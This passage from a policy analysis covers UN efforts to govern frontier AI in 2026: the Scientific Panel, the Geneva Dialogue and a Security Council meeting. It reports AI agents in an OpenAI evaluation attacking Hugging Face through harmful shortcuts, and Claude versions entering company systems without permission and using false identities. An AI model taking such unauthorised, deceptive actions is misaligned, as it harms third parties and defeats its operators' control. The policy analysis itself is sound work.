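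Tucker and colleagues overreach when they write that the system "did exactly what it was built to do". They mean that OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, closed off the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts became the logical route. That is very close to what the Panel means by misalignment. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted an attack on Hugging Face, and a system that follows its training signal to a result its makers did not want is the standard example of misalignment. Tucker and colleagues and the Panel mostly agree on what happened but differ on which part deserves attention.

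The incident was more than an old security problem. Saxe, an expert interviewed by Scientific American, thought that better planning could have limited the breach, although he did not know the details of OpenAI's set-up. He also said that models are now powerful enough for a failed evaluation to spill over into real systems. The same careless test with a weaker model would probably have harmed nobody. Kapoor and Narayanan also look for a middle ground between security specialists and AI safety researchers, who have mostly treated the incidents as an alignment crisis.

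The criticism is strongest on remedies. The three authors think existing liability for corporate misconduct is reason enough to act, without appeal to contested forecasts of catastrophe. The Panel does discuss civil liability, which it calls an established way to make those responsible bear some of the costs of unsafe activity, and it considers how insurers could encourage safer behaviour. It then raises the difficulties of establishing who caused the harm, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and dealing with losses too large for one firm to pay.

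These difficulties are real, and the incident illustrates another. The damage Hugging Face disclosed was small, consisting of access to several credentials and "a limited set of internal datasets". A court order to pay for it would hardly change the behaviour of a company of OpenAI's size. Liability works best once the harm is large, which for frontier risk may be too late. Liability can still complement technical safeguards, and the Panel could have discussed it at greater length, though its terms did not allow it to recommend liability.

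The authors also suspect that developers publicise such stories to make their models look powerful. That is harder to believe here, because Hugging Face announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI admitted its part.

### How governments and companies reacted

Most of the documented reactions were to the incident rather than the brief, and several came before the brief. By mid-August, members of the US Congress had demanded urgent action, according to Hiscott and colleagues. On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". METR's president, Chris Painter, told the senators that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what people had observed from AI systems (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The Panel exists to provide such information, but the senators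 could get it directly from one of the Panel's own sources.

Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, covered the brief on the day it came out. *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) follows the press release closely and repeats its suggestion that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. It includes no comment from a Chinese official, so it shows only that the authorities were content to let the warning circulate.

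AI companies acted on the incidents without waiting for the UN. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, writes that the laboratories quickly locked down their systems after the summer. She argues that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up, and OpenAI's failure to notice the attack for days supports her argument. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face appears to have responded publicly to the brief.

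Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days after the brief came out. The thematic briefs are also meant to inform the second Dialogue, but governments will not hold it until May 2027, about eight months after the Panel published its warning.

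## What happened at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva

Governments met for the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, a few days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*, a preview for UN News, Kawamori (2026) wrote that the meeting's central question was whether AI can benefit all of humanity without causing "catastrophic harm". Several speakers addressed it, and a few made detailed proposals about frontier risk. The two Co-Chairs then did not include frontier risk among the four areas where they saw views converging.

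### Six months of preparation

Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, had appointed two ambassadors as Co-Chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. Tammsaar told reporters that they had worked on the meeting for 248 days, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. From January, the Co-Chairs consulted people online and in person, and they received more than 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the largest share. They credit the Co-Chairs with asking what the Dialogue could add to existing forums, instead of assuming that it would add something.

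In the submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. This does not show that governments oppose work on safety, but their priorities matter most because they control what the UN does next.

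The Co-Chairs merged the resolution's seven subjects into four sessions. The first two covered the opportunities of AI and gaps in access and skills. The third combined safe AI with the compatibility of different countries' rules, and the fourth combined human oversight with human rights. The last two ran at the same time on the second morning, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. A delegation with only one AI specialist therefore had to choose between the safety and human oversight sessions, although loss of control is relevant to both.

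In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned against reducing the meeting to two days of scripted national statements. The Co-Chairs partly avoided this. They set aside an hour on the first morning for the Panel to present its report, three and a half hours over the two days for government speeches, and five hours for thematic sessions. Much of the safety session still went to prepared statements of about three minutes each.

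### Who came, and at what level

Participant counts range from 2,200 to more than 4,200. The lowest is in *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), an account of a follow-up meeting by Global Network Initiative, a group of technology companies and human rights organisations. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers. Tammsaar spoke of more than 4,000 on the opening day, and the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) counted over 4,200 in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*. The higher figures may include people who registered but did not attend.

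The best-supported count of government delegations is 163, which CADE and the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* both give. Tanner and colleagues therefore exaggerate when they write that all 193 member states took part, but 163 is still almost six times the number of countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration.

The leading AI powers were less visible. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at the White House science office, which Tanner and colleagues call participation "at the working level". She addressed the government plenary on the second afternoon, so Aneja and Gupta are wrong to write of America's "absence". She said that industry understands where AI is heading and government does not, and that only voluntary cooperation between them is agile enough for AI security. China's position reached the meeting at least through the joint statement of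 the Group of 77 and China.

Other governments sent more senior people. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, announced a national AI safety and security institute to evaluate advanced systems. Singapore also sent a cabinet minister, India sent a minister of state, and the United Kingdom sent a Foreign Office minister. A director-general from the European Commission spoke for the EU.

Few speakers discussed frontier risk in plenary. Among the first 17 speakers that afternoon, only the EU's representative used the term "frontier AI", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Many ministers described a national AI strategy and asked for computing power, skills or money. Indonesia's minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance". Bahrain's minister came closest to proposing an agreement on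 risk. He said his country was leading exploratory work for a study of a global AI treaty, together with the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body.

Secretary-General António Guterres and a few heads of state gave stronger warnings. A session chair recalled the next day that Guterres had called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. Guterres also renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, a subject the resolution excludes from the Dialogue. Richardson (2026), who attended, reports in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* that several leaders in the final plenary, including the President of Ireland, warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. The leaders argued that only the UN had the legitimacy to stop AI from crossing dangerous thresholds.

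The companies that could cross those thresholds said little in Geneva's formal sessions. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was the most prominent executive to speak. He said that governance had fallen behind AI, but focused on the digital divide, citing AI use of 27% in the global North and 15% in the South. No developer of a leading frontier model spoke in the safety session. The businesses that spoke there were mostly users of AI or advisers to users, such as the Indian IT company Infosys and the accounting firm EY.

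Developers were willing to talk to governments elsewhere. Three weeks earlier, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had joined the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, for a working lunch in Évian, just across Lake Geneva. On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed, a new commission set up by the UN's telecommunications agency held its first meeting in Geneva. Its members include Jack Clark of Anthropic, James Manyika of Google and Smith, alongside heads of state, but Tanner and colleagues report that it made its priority internet access for the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

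### Frontier risk in the session on safe AI

Paula Bogantes Zamora, a Costa Rican minister, and Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, chaired the session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It lasted almost three hours, according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, another automatic transcript. Much of the discussion was about making national rules compatible, which is difficult when rules define the same term differently. Syed Ahmed of Infosys said that "transparency" in one international standard requires a model whose decisions people can explain, whereas under the EU's AI Act it requires evidence such as system logs. Two governments could therefore both certify a frontier model as transparent after checking different things.

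The lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report* gave the clearest account of frontier risks, saying that they "cannot be dismissed as speculative concerns". The writer described how AI could make it easier to carry out attacks with biological weapons, and called keeping powerful agents under human control an "urgent and persistent problem". A speaker from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, warned that an agent can cause severe harm before a person has time to step in. The speaker wanted safety standards to become stricter as agents become more autonomous, much as regulators grade self-driving cars from level 0 to level 5, and wanted every country to help draw red lines.

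In the session, the representative of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, repeated the Panel's warning that agents may not follow instructions. In the postal supply chain, one operator's automated decision, such as a customs flag, immediately affects everyone further along. That is a much smaller danger than a pathogen, but it gives 192 postal services a practical reason to care about the problem.

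Qinghua Lu, the Panel member from Australia's science agency, made the boldest proposal. Speaking for herself and not the Panel, she said that nobody should be allowed to deploy a system whose risk is above a threshold set by the government, and that independent third parties should take part in the evaluation. This resembles the "gates" that some participants suggested at Bletchley in 2023.

The French delegate said companies were already withdrawing models they considered too dangerous, and urged governments to work together on independent evaluation before release. Seema Malhotra, the British minister, described the testing that the UK's AI Security Institute does with its counterparts abroad, but did not ask the UN to take over any of it.

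Incident reporting had the widest support. An adviser from the United Arab Emirates pointed out that when an AI system fails in one country, nothing guarantees that regulators elsewhere will learn from it before the same failure happens again. Latvia asked for compatible reporting, and Bogantes wanted progress on it before the 2027 meeting. They mostly meant records that regulators could learn from. An urgent warning to a government whose servers are under attack would need a different system, with officials on call and agreed channels, but nobody described one.

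People who cannot get into Switzerland benefit less from an equal right to attend the Dialogue. The Centre for Responsible AI, an Indian research centre, had a scheme for collecting reports of harm from the grassroots. The scheme's author, Geetha Raju, could not get a visa in time, so a colleague read her statement. About ten other listed speakers, including the delegates of Iran, Togo and Botswana, did not come forward when the chairs called them.

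Sam Gregory, who heads the human rights group WITNESS, questioned the attention to catastrophe. He said that the instinct in a session on safety is "to reach for catastrophic risk", but that the most widespread harm is already here, in deepfakes and the doubt they cast on real events. He asked the Co-Chairs to treat that harm as a systemic safety risk. Pakistan's delegate complained that a few states and firms set the tests by which everyone judges safety. "A nation cannot trust what it cannot assess", the delegate said, and asked for shared tools and expertise. Gregory's request could draw time away from frontier risk, but Pakistan's could add to the work on it, because a country that learns to evaluate models can check a developer's assurances for itself.

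At the end, Bogantes and Finlay summed up what they had heard. Most of the six tasks of frontier-risk coordination came up in some form.

| Task | Raised in the session by | In the session chairs' closing remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared assessment | Safety Report's lead writer, United Kingdom | Stronger scientific evidence |
| Danger thresholds | Lu, Concordia AI | Not mentioned |
| Testing | France, Latvia, Lu | Independent third-party testing |
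| Incident notification | United Arab Emirates, Latvia, Costa Rica | Shared reporting mechanisms |
| Developer commitments | Japan, France | Building on earlier summit pledges |
| Verification | Finlay, Pakistan | Checks on safety claims |

Thresholds dropped out first, as they had after the Seoul summit. The two chairs endorsed testing and incident reporting for AI in general, so their points would apply to a faulty medical system as much as to a model that helps make a weapon. The organisers asked everyone in the room to find a stranger, agree on one priority in four minutes and hand it in on a Post-it note. All of this was meant to inform the Co-Chairs' summary.

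### A side meeting on extreme risks

On the first day, a separate event in Geneva focused on frontier risk, which the Dialogue had to cover alongside development and trade. There, the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, launched a report proposing a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, the ICT4Peace Foundation and the International Federation of the Red Cross co-hosted the event, and the organisers' account of it is on ICT4Peace's website.

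The report names four extreme risks: AI-powered cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and irreversible loss of control. It includes the use of AI in nuclear command systems under cyberattacks, since shorter decision times could lead to a catastrophic mistake. The formal Dialogue could not have examined that danger because it is military.

Sundeep Waslekar, the think tank's president, suggested that governments agree to count models as high-risk above a computing threshold somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷. Such thresholds normally count the calculations used to train a model. They are easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts, but they are crude because a company that finds a more efficient method could build an equally dangerous model below the threshold. Waslekar also proposed common standards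 for testing before deployment and a register of dangerous incidents. Together, these ideas cover three of the six tasks, including the thresholds that the chairs of the official session left out.

The report's most original idea is that countries in the global South could refuse to import dangerous models and use public purchasing, the size of their markets and their minerals to bargain for safer ones. If a large group of governments bought only models that had passed an agreed test, developers would have a commercial reason to take the test, even if their own governments did not require it. This would work better for chatbots sold to ministries than for models that anyone can download.

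The speakers included the heads of the Inter-Parliamentary Union and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI. Representatives of African governments offered support. The organisers list no frontier developer and no American or Chinese official among the speakers. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, said the key was to get enough influential players working towards the same goal, and that China and the United States were apparently exploring the matter.

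The side meeting did not bind anyone either, but it shows that the Dialogue was also useful for bringing officials and campaigners to one city, where they could discuss subjects that the formal sessions excluded or covered only briefly. At another side event, Richardson heard Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland, call for a path towards an AI governance agency and argue that verification systems could help rebuild trust between states.

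### The four areas of convergence

López told reporters on the first day that the Co-Chairs' summary and the Panel's report would be the basis for the common understandings that governments are to seek in 2027. Governments are therefore less likely to take up a subject in the next round if the Co-Chairs leave it out of their main findings.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the passage in which the Co-Chairs set out four areas of "emerging convergence":

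- AI's promise for sustainable development, provided that people weigh opportunities against risks and countries build capacity
- persistent divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills
- human rights, and in particular the protection of children
- international cooperation, with the UN as a "distinctive convening platform"

The passage does not mention frontier AI, loss of control or incident reporting, and it does not use the word "safe". The Co-Chairs refer to danger only in general terms, as "risks" to weigh against opportunities and as "AI-related harms" to children. CADE identifies the same main themes in the full summary, along with calls for investment in computing power and skills.

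The four areas correspond closely to the four thematic sessions. The Co-Chairs kept compatible rules from the session on safe AI but dropped safety. They also dropped human oversight, which was in the title of the session on human rights.

The Co-Chairs saw convergence on human rights, although governments' statements differed on the subject. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, found no reference to human rights in the statements of the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye or Japan, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to them explicitly. It concludes that a human rights approach to AI divides countries. One defence of the Co-Chairs' treatment of frontier risk is that they were recording agreement, and governments may not agree about it. But by the standard they applied to human rights, they could have reported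 convergence on incident reporting, which several governments requested and nobody in the session on safety opposed.

Their own priorities may explain more. When a reporter asked at the opening what kept them awake at night, Baerbock and Tammsaar both talked about protecting children. Tammsaar, who also chaired the board of UNICEF that year, thought governments could put their political differences aside on this subject. He did call the risks of AI "very real". But hardly anyone objects to protecting children, whereas a sentence about dangerous frontier models would be aimed at a few companies in two powerful countries.

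A diplomatic text can include such a sentence. Later in July, the chair of China's AI conference in Shanghai issued a statement that AI should always remain under human control and that leading companies should develop it "with prudence". Jiemian's text of the statement, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, also mentions the threat that frontier AI poses to power grids and banks. As host, China could shape the wording, but the Co-Chairs in Geneva did not have to negotiate theirs with anyone.

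According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups asked for the summary to include red lines, including a ban on AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. None of these red lines is among the four areas of convergence.

The meeting's practical results were also mostly about cooperation and capacity. The Co-Chairs created an AI Partnership Hub, where governments and organisations can list joint projects, and UN agencies launched an enlarged catalogue of their own AI work. The catalogue shows that the UN itself has a coordination problem, since only 87 of the 623 listed initiatives for building AI skills and capacity involve more than one UN body.

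### Verdicts on the meeting

Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion among experts on 23 July, in which several described the outcome as "glass-half-full". More than one participant saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape AI governance. They also thought the Panel's report had given the UN a way to talk about safety and security as well as capacity. Others found the discussion abstract and could not see where it would lead.

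Aneja and Gupta are more critical. They welcome the range of people consulted but think the Dialogue paid too little attention to who causes the harms it discussed, including the frontier companies that build increasingly powerful systems. The record of the session on safety largely supports them. Finlay asked for more disclosure by developers, but most speakers talked about AI as if no one in particular were building it, and no leading developer was on the platform to answer questions. Aneja and Gupta also object that the UN treats wider access to AI as good in itself, and they want the Dialogue to move on to mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines. That would require governments to agree on rules elsewhere or change the Dialogue's terms.

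The EJIL: Talk! scholars found very little in the governments' statements about where to prevent AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. The recurring theme was universal access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, and the scholars think this theme could produce commitments. This emphasis is discouraging for frontier risk, though not hopeless. If "the ability to govern" came to include the ability to test a model, it would meet Pakistan's demand and also strengthen safety.

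The Global Network Initiative's follow-up meeting produced some of the most specific requests on frontier risk. Participants wanted governments to advance red lines and a "principle of controllability" before the next Dialogue. They also asked the organisers to be more open about how they turn contributions into an agenda. That request is reasonable, because incident reporting had clear support in the session but did not appear in the areas of convergence.

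The less enthusiastic assessments of the Dialogue fit the evidence on frontier risk better. The Dialogue let scientists and campaigners warn far more governments than any AI summit had reached, and some of those governments responded with useful ideas. But no frontier developer took part in the discussion of safety, the United States was represented only at a junior level, and the Co-Chairs included none of the detailed proposals in their areas of convergence. Time is also short. The experts at the Brookings discussion noted that the Panel has a three-year mandate, while the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

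## How a warning could become an agreement in 2027

The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is the first at which governments have to try to agree on something. At the first Dialogue, in Geneva, the Co-Chairs wrote their summary without negotiating it. The New York Co-Chairs must also consult governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities, which then go to the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. This is the only route Resolution 79/325 provides from a Panel finding to a text that governments have agreed on.

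### From a finding to a text

The Panel argued in its September brief that no single country sees enough AI failures to recognise every pattern. For that argument to become an agreement to share incident reports, the Panel would have to repeat it in the annual report it presents in New York, and the Co-Chairs of the Dialogue would have to put incident reporting on the programme. Governments would then have to accept the argument as one of the common understandings and turn it into a decision at the review, for instance by asking states to report serious incidents to a UN office.

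The argument could fail at any of these points, and the third looks the weakest. In paragraph 8 of the resolution, the UN General Assembly limited the common understandings to "priority areas", so they may be little more than a list of subjects. If governments agree in May that incident reporting is a priority, that agreement would not require anyone to report incidents.

Paragraph 8 also requires the Co-Chairs to take into account the summaries of earlier Dialogues and contributions from other stakeholders, but it does not mention the Panel's reports. Egriselda López said in Geneva that the Panel's report would be part of the basis for the common understandings, but she no longer chairs the process. The new Co-Chairs do have to consider the Geneva summary, which does not include frontier risk in its areas of convergence. A warning about loss of control therefore starts with less formal support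 than a call to protect children.

The resolution does not define agreement or say what happens if governments fail to reach it. If they seek consensus, as is usual at the UN, a few reluctant governments could keep a subject off the list. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes this as the main tension in the process. The participation of every country makes the Dialogue legitimate, but it also makes it hard to agree on more than what all of them already accept. López and Rein Tammsaar conceded in their summary that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

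### The new Co-Chairs and the advice they have received

On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed the UN ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, Jihoon Cha and Mutryce Agatha Williams, as the next two Co-Chairs of the Dialogue. According to EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026), the aim of their meeting is to include countries at different levels of technological development. That is close to the wording of the resolution and gives little indication of their priorities. In mid-November they were still working out a roadmap.

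South Korea has more history with frontier risk than most countries that could hold the chair. It hosted the 2024 summit at which ministers planned to draw up danger thresholds. Its president was also due to chair a Security Council debate on AI in September 2025, with Yoshua Bengio among the speakers, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This history doesn't commit Cha to anything, but he should already recognize frontier risk as an issue.

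The Center on International Cooperation at New York University has offered the most developed advice on using the Panel's work. Joris de Mooij's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), published by the Center, suggests that the Co-Chairs treat the Panel as a "trusted scientific compass" for the consultations and for the structure of the meeting. This would help make up for the Panel's absence from paragraph 8. The Co-Chairs could, for example, group the sessions around the Panel's findings instead of repeating the four broad themes of Geneva, or ask the scientists to brief delegates before bargaining starts.

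The Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue, too late for diplomats who begin consultations in the winter. They will have the preliminary report of July 2026 and any thematic briefs the Panel has issued by then. A brief early in 2027 on how other industries define and report accidents could influence the common understandings more than a chapter on the same subject in the annual report in May. De Mooij argued in September that the months between the two meetings would determine whether the Dialogue could turn broad participation into a shared political understanding.

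In an earlier, bolder plan from January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation proposed a roadmap in the form of a single framework instrument, with annexes that governments could negotiate and carry out. One of its three pillars combined shared scientific capacity with a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The other two dealt with fair access to AI and with making national rules compatible. The annexes help because governments that cannot agree on testing could still finish the annex on skills, but they could also stop there and leave testing unresolved.

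### A review that may also decide whether the bodies continue

Under paragraph 12 of the resolution, the General Assembly may use the same review to decide on "the continuation of the terms of reference" of the Panel and the Dialogue. The word "may" leaves it free to renew them, rewrite them, end them or do nothing. If it does nothing, the Panel would not close immediately, since its members' three-year terms run until early 2029. The Dialogue would be in a weaker position, because the resolution calls for a meeting every year but names a host event only for 2026 and 2027.

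The review is also the best opportunity to add what the 2025 negotiators left out, such as voluntary sharing of test results and incident reports. But once the terms are reopened, governments that oppose a stronger Panel could weaken them, for example by taking away the Panel's freedom to choose the subjects of its briefs.

The Panel will publish its first full annual report about four months before governments may decide its future. Members who want the Panel to survive have a reason to avoid offending those governments, although a bland report would also weaken the case for keeping it. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, so the United States cannot end the Panel or the Dialogue alone. It had little support when it opposed the Panel in February 2026. The Panel's dependence on voluntary donations may threaten it more than a hostile vote would.

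### What the wait means for a fast-moving technology

OpenAI's disclosure of a dangerous failure in July 2026 warned governments about ten months before the next Dialogue and fourteen months before the review. The Panel's finding that the length of software tasks agents can complete doubles every four to seven months gives a rough idea of how far AI might advance in that time. Dividing the wait by the doubling time gives the number of doublings, and raising 2 to that number gives the factor by which task length would grow.

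| Stage | Wait from July 2026 | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Dialogue, May 2027 | About 10 months | 1.4 to 2.5 | 2.7 to 5.7 times |
| Review of the Compact, September 2027 | About 14 months | 2 to 3.5 | 4 to 11 times |

Suppose that in July 2026 an agent could complete, on its own, a task that takes a skilled programmer one working day. By the Dialogue, its successors would manage tasks of roughly three to six working days. By the review, they would manage tasks of four to eleven days, which at the upper end is more than two working weeks.

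This calculation extrapolates a trend in certain software tasks and does not forecast danger. An agent that can work for eleven days is not eleven times as likely to escape its operators as one that can work for one day, and the trend may slow or accelerate before September 2027. Even at the slower pace, though, governments relying on evidence from July 2026 would be setting priorities for agents no longer at the frontier. The Panel cannot change the meeting dates, but it can reduce this problem by publishing briefs with newer evidence.

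The wait also depends on the month of the failure. A failure in April 2027 would reach ministers within weeks. If one happened in October 2027, just after the review is due to begin, there might be no meeting scheduled until the Assembly arranged a third Dialogue.

### The Security Council meets in nine days

The UN has a much faster forum in the Security Council. On 14 September 2026, a French diplomatic source said the Council would probably discuss AI the following week (Lecourrier.vn, *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l’ONU la semaine prochaine*, 2026). It met on 23 September, 64 days after OpenAI's disclosure. France used its presidency of the Council that month to call the meeting.

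The Security Council had debated AI before, but the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes this meeting as the Council's first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. France argued for involving the Council because AI makes expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, and people can use that expertise for harmful as well as peaceful purposes.

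Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, gave his reasons more fully in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). He cited the attack on Hugging Face and cases in which versions of Anthropic's model Claude entered a company's systems without permission and used false identities to try to release malicious code. He thought it naive to assume that governments knew about every incident.

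Barrot also got the people whom Geneva had lacked. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, spoke in person, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face joined by video. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their requests:

- Altman wanted common standards for measuring what frontier systems can do, a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could share newly found threats.
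- Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for ways to verify commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and notification of incidents that matter for global security.
- Delangue suggested making companies share complete agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. He warned against science-fiction imagery and thought the greatest danger was an imbalance of AI power between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else.

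Delangue had an example of that imbalance. His company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026).

Bengio went furthest, telling the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent" and rejecting the companies' claim that competition keeps them from slowing down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. He wanted developers to prove to independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. He also called for licences and compulsory liability insurance, as in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy.

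These were recommendations, which Bengio had declined to make for the Panel in July. His published speech does not mention the Panel, so he was presumably speaking for himself, but Xinhua described him as the Panel's Co-Chair. A government that dislikes licensing could now portray the Panel's next warning as part of a campaign. But it is hard to see how a scientist who believes the danger is imminent could address the Security Council without saying what he thinks it should do.

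All four speakers asked for better incident reporting. The idea also had wide support in the safety session in Geneva, and both the company that caused the July attack and the company that suffered it now backed it. If Cha and Williams want the common understandings to include a frontier-risk subject, incident reporting is the obvious candidate.

### Five governments that can say no

The five permanent members responded differently. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, describes all five statements. France wanted countries to write rules together within the UN, and the United Kingdom stressed safety, transparency from companies and better preparation for accidents. For the United States, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause. Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls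 and wanted dialogue to be based on consensus between governments. Southeast Net's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, backed the UN as the main channel and hoped for an early global framework with broad consensus.

Neither of Xinhua's reports on the meeting mentions a resolution or a joint statement. Five weeks later, Barrot called the meeting the first stage of a regulatory effort that would take time but that he considered irreversible. The Council heard a warning much sooner than the Dialogue could have, but did not act on it.

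Under the UN Charter, a substantive Security Council decision needs nine of 15 votes and no vote against from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Procedural decisions, such as whether to hold a meeting, are exempt from the veto. A determined Council president can therefore get frontier AI onto the agenda in nine days and still have almost no chance of passing binding rules on it. Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. The United States would very probably veto a resolution that obliged American developers to submit their models for testing, and China could use its veto to protect its own companies.

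Despite the veto, the Security Council can adopt measures that all five permanent members accept. In 2004 it unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons could follow that model, particularly if it targeted non-state groups, since none of the five wants terrorists to have such weapons. A duty to notify other states of serious incidents would be harder to agree on, because a government might have to reveal what its leading company had built. The Council can also discuss military rivalry, which the General Assembly excluded from the work of the Panel and the Dialogue.

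Acting through the Security Council would be faster but less representative. Only 15 countries sit on the Council, and the Stimson Center, an American think tank, observed after the 2025 debate that its permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. The UN's advisory body found that 118 countries were outside every major AI initiative, and most of them would have no vote on Council rules that could bind them.

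On 24 November, António Guterres told the Council that governments should use the slower bodies, the Dialogue and the Panel, to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also wanted them to work towards a multilateral framework with independent oversight. These goals go far beyond the "priority areas" in paragraph 8, and he will not be in office to press for them. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that he is stepping down after a decade, at a critical moment for AI governance. His successor will have been in office for about four months when the second Dialogue opens.

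## What the United States, China and other governments want from the UN bodies

According to the Panel's first report, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and all other countries shared the remaining 10%. Developers need clusters like these to train frontier models, so this concentration limits what governments can achieve in any forum, including in New York in May 2027.

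An agreement between governments to have every very large model tested before release would cover at most a quarter of the computing power used for such models if only the United States refused, up to 85% if only China refused, and no more than 10% if both refused.

China matters more than its 15% share of computing power suggests. Its institutions produced 35 notable AI models in 2025, about a third of the total, compared with 59 from the United States and 13 from the rest of the world. Chinese developers also release many models that anyone can download, and the Panel points out that the producer of such a model can't see how people use it or stop them from misusing it. An agreement without China would do little about a dangerous Chinese model once it was online, even in the countries that had signed.

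A few other governments have some leverage through the chip industry. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips. The Panel lists both among the firms that each have at least 80% of the world market for one step in the supply chain. The Dutch or Taiwanese authorities could delay new computing clusters by blocking exports, but neither is likely to use this leverage against the United States. The Netherlands has joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI, and Taiwan has endorsed its principles, Tanner and colleagues report.

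The European Union has a different kind of leverage, because it can set conditions for selling AI to its 450 million people. That leverage is weaker over systems that a company uses only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, for example, were taking part in one of OpenAI's own evaluations.

### Three questions about support

In the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers raised AI, compared with five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. We can tell little from these counts about what the speakers would agree to. A government may back the Panel and the Dialogue because it hopes for training and computing power, but not want to discuss loss of control over AI there. Another may welcome that discussion but refuse any limit on what its own companies build.

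| | Supports the two bodies? | Wants them to discuss frontier risk? | Accepts international limits on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No, but takes part in the Dialogue | Prefers direct talks with China | No |
| China | Yes | Yes, in general terms | Favours shared rules in principle, but did not join a September appeal for binding measures |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes, and has its own binding rules |
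| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Has mainly offered its own testing work |
| India | Takes part | Stresses access and skills | Has favoured voluntary measures |
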